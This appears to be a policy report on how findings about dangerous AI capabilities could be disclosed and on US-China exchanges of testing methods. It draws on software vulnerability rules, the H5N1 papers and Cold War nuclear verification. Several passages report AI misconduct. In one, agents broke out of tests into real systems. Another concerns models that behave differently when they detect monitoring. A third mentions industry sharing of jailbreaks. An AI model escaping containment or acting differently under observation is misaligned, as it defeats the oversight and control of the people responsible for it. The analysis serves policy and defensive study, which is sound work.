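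### Where AI capabilities differ from software flaws

The routine works best when a product has an owner who can repair it. The developer of a closed AI model can partly do this by adding a filter or restricting access. But if the model can break into hospital networks, the hospitals also have to strengthen their systems, which the developer can't do for them. The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

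Jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals, resemble ordinary software flaws because the developer can often block them. Software flaws found by a model fit the usual disclosure process even better, since each has a vendor that can issue a patch. When UK AISI used several models to look for flaws in its own systems, disclosure was especially simple because the institute both found the flaws and ran the systems. Disclosure could be much harder if a model found hundreds of flaws in other people's products, because every vendor would need time to check the reports and write fixes.

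An embargo on a capability finding also has no clear end point. For a software flaw, the embargo can naturally end when the vendor fixes it. For a closed model's capability, it could end when open models are about to catch up, because attackers will then no longer need access to the closed model. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. An embargo that outlasted that lag would mostly keep defenders uninformed.

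Z.ai reversed the usual order with GLM-5.3. It published the finding at once and delayed the weights, which were what attackers needed.

### Proposals to adapt the practice to AI

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a reporting system based loosely on software disclosure and developed with the help of interviews with 66 experts. Anyone who finds a dangerous capability, such as a developer or an outside tester, would report it to a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious it was and pass important reports to defenders, including government agencies, AI companies and firms that make synthetic DNA. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability.

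Withholding dangerous-capability findings works only if malicious actors either don't yet know that the capability exists or can't get a system that has it. An open-weight release usually gives them access to such a system immediately, and they learn of the capability soon afterwards. The proposal therefore suits a closed model before release much better than an open one after release.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented case. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, the developer tightens security, and they use the model to find flaws for the infrastructure's operators to patch. When an adversary builds a comparable model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

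The example is useful because it shows defenders using the dangerous capability themselves. But a one-year gap now looks optimistic, since GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by only about four months.

Interviewees also gave reasons why finders might stay silent. Companies worry that the government will leak their secrets and that sharing results with competitors will break antitrust law. A tester who gets nuclear information from a model could be prosecuted for having it. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, an American executive order required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

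They also suggest that a government could warn any other government a capability might affect, bilaterally or through groups of allies. They don't say how to treat a rival that is both a possible victim and a possible attacker.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) focus more on flaws in AI systems than on dangerous abilities. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, they propose standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer. Sharing reports matters because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

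The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs a private information exchange among its members. In March 2025, they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines capabilities of concern as those that could cause large-scale harm, such as capabilities useful for weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous operation. The members therefore agreed to exchange dangerous findings and some of the methods for getting past safeguards.

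The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. They have also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for cyber and biological risks. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies and to circulate some tools that are too dangerous to publish. It gives no figures for how much members have shared or how often a report led to a fix, so outsiders can't judge how well the exchange works.

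The Frontier Model Forum also wants developers to talk to governments early. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes voluntary briefings on new capabilities, emerging threats and preliminary test results. The arrangement depends on a fairly small group whose members have agreed to confidentiality and have some reason to keep one another's trust. A rival government would have less reason to keep information confidential if its own hackers could use it.

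### China's 48-hour rule

The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) says that for at least a decade Chinese researchers dominated the leading hacking contests and companies' reward programmes for reporting software flaws. The Chinese government then stopped them from competing abroad. In 2017 the head of the security company Qihoo 360 called software flaws "important strategic resources" that should stay in China.

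In July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued rules on flaws in network products that took effect that September. Their stated purpose is partly defensive. Vendors must make sure flaws are patched promptly and help users protect themselves, according to Mok's summary in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). But vendors must also report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

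Some of the rules resemble ordinary good practice. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the vendor and the ministry, and they may not exaggerate how serious it is. The main difference is that the state learns of every flaw under embargo. Mandiant, an American security company, estimated that a typical flaw took nine days to go from report to patch in 2018 and 2019. At that pace, the ministry would know about the flaw at least a week before the public could install a fix. If the vendor used CERT/CC's full 45 days, the ministry would know at least 43 days before.

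The Log4j case showed how government reporting requirements can conflict with coordinated disclosure. Log4j is free software that many programs use to record their activity. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in it and privately told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it, which was the correct first step under coordinated disclosure. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported the flaw to them.

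In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) infer from the case that Chinese researchers must apparently also report flaws they find in other companies' products. If so, a Chinese AI developer whose model found a new flaw in an American browser might have to tell both the ministry and the browser's maker. US export rules generally allow an American tester to report a flaw to a Chinese vendor, but the tester should expect the ministry to learn of it within two days. If American products contained the same faulty code, the report could expose American companies. A capability score alone would probably not trigger the rule, because it doesn't identify a flaw in any product.

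American policy has also weakened the exchange. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the Atlantic Council found that some Chinese companies reported far fewer flaws after the United States put them on its Entity List, even before China's rules took effect.

Microsoft gives security companies in many countries early warning of serious flaws that it is about to patch. In 2025 it stopped giving several Chinese participants sample attack code, but tried to keep some of the exchange going by offering them a general written description instead. They could still learn that a flaw existed, but would have to do more work to attack it or to build a precise defence.

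### Whether the reports reach state hackers

There is good evidence that reports in the ministry's database can reach Chinese intelligence. The ministry must share reports with the police and with CNCERT/CC, China's national centre for responding to cyber incidents. Cary and Del Rosso found that the centre's partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. Another partner was Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that researchers had linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

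The evidence that hackers use these reports is less direct. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws in the year after the rule took effect, and called the rule a "likely" cause. But its observations cover less than a year, and the groups may have found or bought the flaws elsewhere. In 2017 the company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the Ministry of State Security had delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them, but that study concerned an older, voluntary database.

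The older database still collects flaws from private companies. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that its 151 partner companies must provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. These figures add up the minimum requirements for membership, so they don't show how many flaws the companies sent or how many were new. Cary and Del Rosso think the Ministry of State Security almost certainly checks the flaws for offensive use, which is a reasonable inference about an intelligence service, though they haven't observed it.

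Public reports of flaws in industrial control systems also fell sharply. One Chinese database published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had passed the missing reports to vendors, the vendors' patches should eventually have made the flaws public. One foreign company told the researchers that it was sending the ministry the flaws it found but receiving none that others had found in its products. That account comes from a single unnamed company, and part of the fall could be due to reports being held until patches were ready.

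None of this evidence traces a particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack. Outsiders also can't see how the ministry's database works, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use it. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that the database could help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a patch exists, which would be an advantage over the American system.

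Still, a government deciding whether to warn Beijing needs to compare the likely harm with the benefit to defenders. A known route to an intelligence service is enough to make the harm plausible, even without proof that hackers will use the warning.

### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed roughly 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to model human influenza. As few as five mutations could be enough to make it airborne. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had made another airborne virus with an H5 component. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

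The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Before these experiments, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. The board thought governments needed to know that it could so they could prepare, but that publishing the details would do more harm than good. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) includes the board's statements.

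The advice wasn't binding, and it depended on having a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle to redact the papers only if the US government created a way to do this, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* (2012). In January 2012 the researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for 60 days to allow time for discussion.

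In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, who read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was "not viable", for three main reasons:

- The researchers had used well-known techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing.
- Laboratories that monitor bird flu could use the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild.
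- Nobody had a practical way to get the details to all the right laboratories, in many countries, and keep them confidential.

The group was not neutral, because it included people directly involved in the research. But it also had a practical objection, which was that details needed by hundreds of monitoring laboratories would be hard to keep secret. This objection did not depend on how dangerous the details were.

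The NSABB met again in March to review revised papers, hear clarifications from the scientists and receive a classified security briefing. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some changes. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the new versions would not let anyone misuse the research soon, because the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. The board also worried that withholding useful health information would damage cooperation with other countries.

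The six dissenters thought the paper would help someone make a dangerous virus almost immediately. They also doubted the benefits, since natural viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. The two sides mainly disagreed about the facts. Even the majority wanted to withhold any further details that would show how to make a virus both lethal and airborne.

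### The Dutch export licence

After the board's approval, the Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication, but export control was their only legal tool, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). European Union rules on weapons-related exports covered dangerous flu viruses and technical data about them. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received it on 27 April 2012. His paper appeared in June, a month after Kawaoka's.

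Erasmus then took the government to court, arguing that the work was basic research and used methods already in the public domain, both of which the European rules exempt. In September 2013 a Dutch court disagreed. It held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", and that scientists couldn't decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). Fouchier had sometimes described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which did not help Erasmus's case.

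An appeals court annulled the ruling in summer 2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to sue over. That left unresolved whether the paper had needed a licence. The same uncertainty could affect an AI evaluation, which may count as basic research when a university runs it and as product testing when a company does.

In 2013 Fouchier pointed out that the European list did not include H7N9, a bird flu virus that had recently killed 43 people in China. He was planning similar experiments on it. A list of dangerous AI capabilities could likewise omit a new one.

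### Which part is dangerous

The proposals for H5N1 and AI conflict less than they seem to, because "method" means different things in the two fields. The methods in the H5N1 papers were steps for making a dangerous virus, whereas AI evaluation methods usually measure a model that already exists. The closest equivalent in influenza research is testing whether a healthy ferret catches the virus from a sick one, which is of little use to someone who doesn't already have a dangerous virus.

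Measuring a dangerous capability can also create it. Fouchier's team passed the H5N1 virus from sick ferrets to healthy ones, and it gained its last two mutations and became airborne. Some elicitation also creates capability. Wei and colleagues made a model better at hacking by training it on its own successful runs.

The word "finding" is just as ambiguous. The NSABB wanted to publish the finding that H5N1 could become airborne in mammals but withhold the specific mutations, which were also findings. AI testers make a similar distinction when they publish a model's score on "The Last Ones" but not the transcript.

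| Case | General conclusion | What enables harm | Who needs details for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | A product is vulnerable | Attack code, or enough detail to write it | The vendor |
| H5N1 | The virus can become airborne | The mutations and the steps that produced them | Monitoring laboratories and vaccine makers |
| Closed AI model | The model can carry out an attack | Access without safeguards, tuned scaffolds, transcripts | The developer and owners of likely targets |
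| Open-weight AI model | The model can carry out an attack | The public weights, tuned scaffolds, transcripts | Owners of likely targets |

In each case, the danger also depends on what the recipient still lacks, so withholding the dangerous part works only if outsiders can't easily reconstruct it. The H5N1 redactions looked weak because the techniques were familiar, and withholding advice to give a model more tokens would be weak for the same reason. A private set of virology questions or a scaffold tuned for one model would be harder to replace, so there is more reason to protect it.

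Defenders may need the same details that attackers want, just as the laboratories monitoring influenza needed to know the mutations. In March 2012 the NSABB called for a secure way to share such information with people who had a legitimate need for it, but this came too late to help with the two papers. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum's exchange lets companies share some of this information with each other. A comparable arrangement between the United States and China would have to name the people on each side who could see the sensitive details. China's rule on software flaws shows why a promise of confidentiality from one company or laboratory would not be enough.

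## Whether sharing only methods builds trust between rival states

Washington and Beijing could avoid relying on promises of confidentiality by exchanging only methods that would do little harm if they leaked. Supporters of talks often hope such exchanges would also build trust. A sceptic would answer that they can't, because a government that meant to cheat would share harmless methods as readily as an honest one.

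### What a signal has to cost

The sceptic's argument comes from the theory of costly signals, which the political scientist Andrew Kydd applied to rival states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, so a gesture that carries no risk can't distinguish the two.

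A simplified example shows why. A government is deciding whether to share something with a rival. It thinks the rival will cooperate in return with probability *p*, which would be worth *v*, and will otherwise exploit what it receives, causing a loss *L*. The government gains on average by sharing if

L < v × p / (1 − p).

Suppose a trustworthy government values mutual cooperation at 10 and an untrustworthy one values it at 3. If *p* is 50%, the first will risk a loss of up to 10 and the second a loss of up to 3. Only the trustworthy government would therefore share something whose misuse would cause a loss of 5, so sharing it signals trustworthiness. Both would share a formula for error bars, whose misuse would cause no loss, so a rival would learn nothing about their intentions from receiving it. Neither would share something whose misuse would cause a loss of 12.

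If each side thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other will cooperate, the limits fall to 2.5 and 0.75. Governments that distrust each other therefore have to start with risks that are small but not zero. This creates a difficulty for the proposal to share methods and withhold findings, because a rival learns less about a government's intentions when that government carefully shares only harmless methods.

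The sceptic may overstate how easy the exchange is. An American official who meets Chinese testers may suffer politically at home, where the cabinet is divided over China. Washington could also learn from a refusal. If Beijing declined even to compare error bars, Washington could reasonably conclude that Beijing had little interest in cooperating on anything harder.

Trager (2010) found in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that words alone can also change how states see an adversary's intentions. The paper models crises in which a threatened state can arm, realign its alliances or strike first. A threat is more believable when making it risks provoking one of these responses. An offer to compare testing practices carries no such risk, so Trager's result is a weak reply to the sceptic.

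Few studies have tested these theories on real states. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, note that there is little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

### What shared methods can do without trust

Shared methods may be useful even if they reveal nothing about intentions, partly because they let each side check more of what the other later claims. Suppose Chinese testers report that a Chinese open-weight model solved 30 of 100 public hacking tasks, and American testers run the same model and find that it solves 55. The 25-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the Chinese testers allowed 2.5 million tokens per task and the Americans allowed 50 million, the larger budget might explain the whole difference. If both had agreed on the budget, the scaffold and the scoring in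 advance, American officials would have good reason to ask what the Chinese side had done differently.

This benefit would go mostly to the United States. With common methods, the US government could check most claims about Chinese models, because most of them have open weights, but the Chinese government would still have to take claims about closed American models on trust. A Chinese official might reasonably see a method-only exchange as a better deal for the Americans.

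Sharing methods could also help keep a state from mistaking an accident for an attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of tests and into real systems. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. Officials who already knew how the other country isolates its test agents, and what the agents' activity usually looks like, could compare the intrusion with that. But a state could exploit this by disguising an attack as a failed test, so the shared knowledge would help only if investigators could also see some records of the incident.

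Two governments can agree on a term but mean different things by it. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of their May summit and found that they used "strategic stability" in different senses. The same could easily happen with "safety testing", since a Chinese assessment may mainly concern forbidden political content. Two teams that had to score the same transcript would quickly discover the difference.

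The remaining benefit is that the people involved get to know one another. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues from Cold War experience that early contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Contact is less useful if the officials who attend lack technical knowledge or are replaced at every meeting.

### Measuring nuclear explosions

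The closest Cold War parallel is the measurement of nuclear tests, which began badly. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs agreed in Geneva on the outline of a network for detecting nuclear explosions. A few months later, the Americans presented data from new underground tests, which suggested that the network would miss more explosions than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators suspected that the data were a pretext for backing out. The same could happen with AI. A token budget that two governments agree on this year may be far too low next year, and a government that asked for a higher one might look as if it were changing the rules to suit itself.

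Seismologists tried again in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts that included Americans and Soviets. The superpowers had already banned tests in the atmosphere, but a treaty banning all tests was not close. The group worked out how stations around the world should record, report and combine seismic signals, and held its first large trial in 1984. At first its members mostly exchanged summary measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was, and full recordings became routine only later. They left governments to decide whether a particular signal came from a bomb.

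The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996, 20 years after the group started, and its monitoring system drew heavily on the group's work. The treaty has still not entered into force. The seismologists kept working through some of the worst years of the Cold War, which supports the claim that technical contacts can survive a political quarrel, but there is little sign that their work ended the quarrel. Once governments wanted a treaty for other reasons, the work saved time because negotiators didn't have to invent a monitoring system from scratch.

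The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went further. In 1974 the two superpowers had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it, and American officials had accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking the limit. The accusation depended on seismic readings. A simple formula for the magnitude *M* of the waves from an explosion of *Y* kilotons is

M = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

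where *a* depends on the rock at the test site. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada. If that added 0.35 to the magnitude, which is close to what many seismologists estimated, an analyst who used Nevada's value of *a* would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 440.

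In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred seismic measurement. The scientists could compare the two methods on the same explosions. Both governments kept their weapon designs secret and limited what the visitors' instruments could pick up.

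They did share some findings, however. They exchanged the yields of several earlier tests, because calculating *a* for a site requires some explosions of known size. Agreeing on a formula alone would not have resolved the original misunderstanding. The AI equivalent of a known explosion is an open-weight model that both sides test, with both disclosing their results.

In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules that used both kinds of measurement, and the 1974 treaty finally took effect that December. The experiment clearly influenced the rules, since it had tested the same techniques. It is less clear that the experiment created trust. By 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already halted his country's tests for about a year and a half and signed a treaty under which it destroyed roughly twice as many missiles as the United States. These were costly signals, and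 Kydd uses Gorbachev's policy as his own example. The experiment probably took place because the leaders already wanted an agreement.

The experiment did produce working contacts, although nobody had planned it for that purpose. Some of the weapons scientists who met at the test sites worked together to protect nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon. It kept the codes and the details of the locks on its own weapons secret. RAND treats the case as an example of a country making a competitor safer to be safer itself.

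It is hard to tell how much difference the sharing made. Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to keep control of their weapons, and might have developed similar locks without help. The sharing did not depend on trust, and it did not obviously create any. An accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans whatever Moscow's intentions were, so the United States stood to gain even from helping a hostile government. There is a similar argument for telling Chinese developers how to avoid testing their AI models too weakly.

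RAND warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer might also make it more capable, and suggests that exchanging risk-management procedures or incident reports may be safer than technical cooperation. This advice does not match the proposal to share methods and withhold findings, because an incident report describes what a system did and is therefore closer to a finding than to a method.

### Nuclear contacts with China

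American and Chinese nuclear experts have a history of sharing technical methods. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes how cooperation grew after the political opening of the early 1970s. The United States was far ahead in the field and China was eager to learn. The two countries are much closer in AI, so a useful technique could change who is ahead.

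Nuclear contacts between the United States and China have been fragile. In the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged methods for guarding and tracking nuclear material, but the programme ended late in the decade amid American allegations that China had stolen weapon designs. Non-governmental contacts have lasted better. Between 2014 and 2020, a Stanford centre worked with Chinese experts on preventing nuclear and radiological terrorism, among other subjects. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, say this work built on long relationships between scientists in the two countries.

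Ten years ago the two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that tries to reduce nuclear risks. Experts still met there in July 2026 for unofficial talks, held since 2018. This is some evidence that contacts outlast the political conditions that produced them. But decades of technical exchange did not stop the two governments from becoming rivals.

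### The official AI talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement, and no second round followed. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz.

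Talks resumed under President Trump. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to discuss AI safety protocols, the Greek newspaper To Vima reported. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

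The leaders accepted the idea at the White House later that week. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the official American summary announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry gave a similar account. Neither government made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

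On 10 November, Bessent added the exchange of testing practices. The Straits Times reported that he expected it to cover testing of advanced models "before their release". This matters because the most sensitive American results come from unreleased models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table shows what the public record contains from each stage.

| Date | Occasion | Form of the record | What it covers |
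|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Separate statements | Risks and each side's approach to them |
| September 2026 | White House summit | Separate written statements | AI dialogue and incident channel |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent's speech | Prepared remarks | Expected exchange of testing practices |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen summit | Chinese written account | AI security risks and human control |
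| 20 November 2026 | Bessent's interview and Trump's press briefing | Spoken remarks | Humans in military decisions, "joint guardrails" |

### Whether any exchange has taken place

No public report confirms that the two governments have exchanged testing practices, though they may have done so privately. The only public evidence of the plan is one American official's statement of what he expected.

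The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention testing. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the state news agency's version, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump calls for stronger cooperation on "super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which could eventually include AI testing.

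Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

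The September statements had set the next round of the dialogue for November. It is unclear whether technical officials met separately or only the leaders spoke. The difference matters for evaluation because the two presidents are unlikely to have discussed technical details such as token budgets.

### What the two sides want

A scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, has argued that neither country needs to share its models' parameters, but that American companies should disclose their models' risks first. This is close to the reverse of Bessent's plan, which includes an offer to discuss how testers look for dangers but no offer to tell Beijing what they found.

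Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026) that working teams should now put the presidents' earlier understandings into practice. Some Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious, claiming that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). They also predicted, correctly, that American controls would tighten anyway.

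American officials say the talks are compatible with staying ahead in AI. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has asked for more transparency between the two countries, but has not publicly offered Beijing any evaluation results for unreleased American models.

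Actions in other fields give a more mixed picture of each side's intentions. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but soon extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals that American manufacturers need. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* describes the extension as China keeping its side of the trade truce for now.

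Beijing sacrificed an easy way to retaliate by extending the suspension, so the extension is better evidence that it wants calm than any exchange of formulas would be. It is still only weak evidence that Beijing can be trusted. China can end the suspension later, and a Commerce Ministry researcher said it had "many options". The extension also doesn't show whether China would report honestly on a dangerous model.

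### What analysts expect

Analysts disagree more about how far talks can go than about whether they are worthwhile. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He thinks official talks matter because Chinese participants need approval from the top. This is a reason to hold a formal exchange even on methods that researchers can already find online.

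At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, testing models that behave differently when they detect monitoring, and building test environments that can contain them. He expects something short of cooperation, but better than unrestrained competition. His topics suit a method-only exchange because each government would benefit if the other's test agents stopped escaping, and because neither has a settled method in these areas to give away.

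James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a model. He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such a negotiation. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Shared measurements could help supply the missing data, but only if the two sides also disclosed some results.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more pessimistic. According to VOA, he told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. He still thought a dialogue could help build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the easiest first step was to discuss how each country sees the risks.

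Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought technical staff would probably have to run the notification channel, and that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information. Shared testing methods could help the staff agree on which incidents are serious, but they would be of little use if companies didn't report incidents to their own governments.

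### Whether methods would satisfy Beijing

Sharing only methods would not meet the CICIR scholar's request, because Chinese officials could learn how an American tester measures hacking ability without learning which unreleased model can break into a bank.

Washington could partly meet it by privately notifying Beijing a few days before American companies announce cyber findings. The companies already announce many of these findings, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating, so the notice would reveal little that Beijing wouldn't soon read. Washington could disclose only that a model had crossed a threshold, without scores or transcripts. Like a warning about a software flaw, the notice would give both Chinese defenders and Chinese hackers a slight head start. An equivalent notice about biological weapons would be riskier, since developers publish less on that subject.

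Such a notice would also be a better signal than a formula because it would carry a small risk, as Kydd argues a signal should when two states distrust each other.

The demand that Americans go first is harder to settle. A Chinese official could argue that the most dangerous capabilities usually appear first in American models. An American official could reply that the world needs warnings from Chinese developers more, because they release weights that nobody can take back. Z.ai has already given a warning about GLM-5.3. Chinese companies may be less willing to give more warnings if American officials use them to advertise American products, as they used CAISI's report on DeepSeek.

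The two governments could avoid arguing over who goes first by disclosing at the same time. For example, each could hand over a short list of thresholds that its companies' models had crossed in the past six months. The lists would be hard to verify, but a government that left out a threshold would damage its credibility if the model's abilities later became public.

A government can also send a costly signal without giving its rival anything. If Washington required independent tests before any American release, or Beijing required them before a developer published weights, that country's own companies would spend time and money complying. The government would still benefit from safer models at home if its rival did nothing in return, so it would risk less than if it handed over secrets.

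### Observable signs of trust

Outsiders can't see trust directly, but they can watch for behaviour that would be unlikely without it. Several signs would mean more than another joint promise:

- One government reports an incident involving its own country's model before the other discovers it.
- A government shares a result that embarrasses one of its own companies, and the other side can reproduce it.
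- Testers in both countries run the same open-weight model, disclose where their scores differ and correct a mistake that the other side found.
- The same technical staff keep meeting after a quarrel over chips or Taiwan.
- A government acts on a warning from the other, for instance by telling its hospitals to patch a system, without first demanding proof that would expose the source.
- Each side gradually shares more sensitive material, and none of it turns up in an attack.

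Even these signs are ambiguous. A government might report a minor incident to earn credit while hiding a major one, and material that never turns up in an attack may have been useless to the other side's hackers. Several such acts over a few years, including some expensive ones, would be much stronger evidence than any single act.

Friendly summits are weaker evidence. Xi welcomed Trump at Shenzhen's airport with a hug, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the warmth may have had more to do with slowing the dispute over chips. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A written statement from that meeting would show more commitment than the public record did in November if it mentioned evaluation, set a date for testers to meet and named who would attend.
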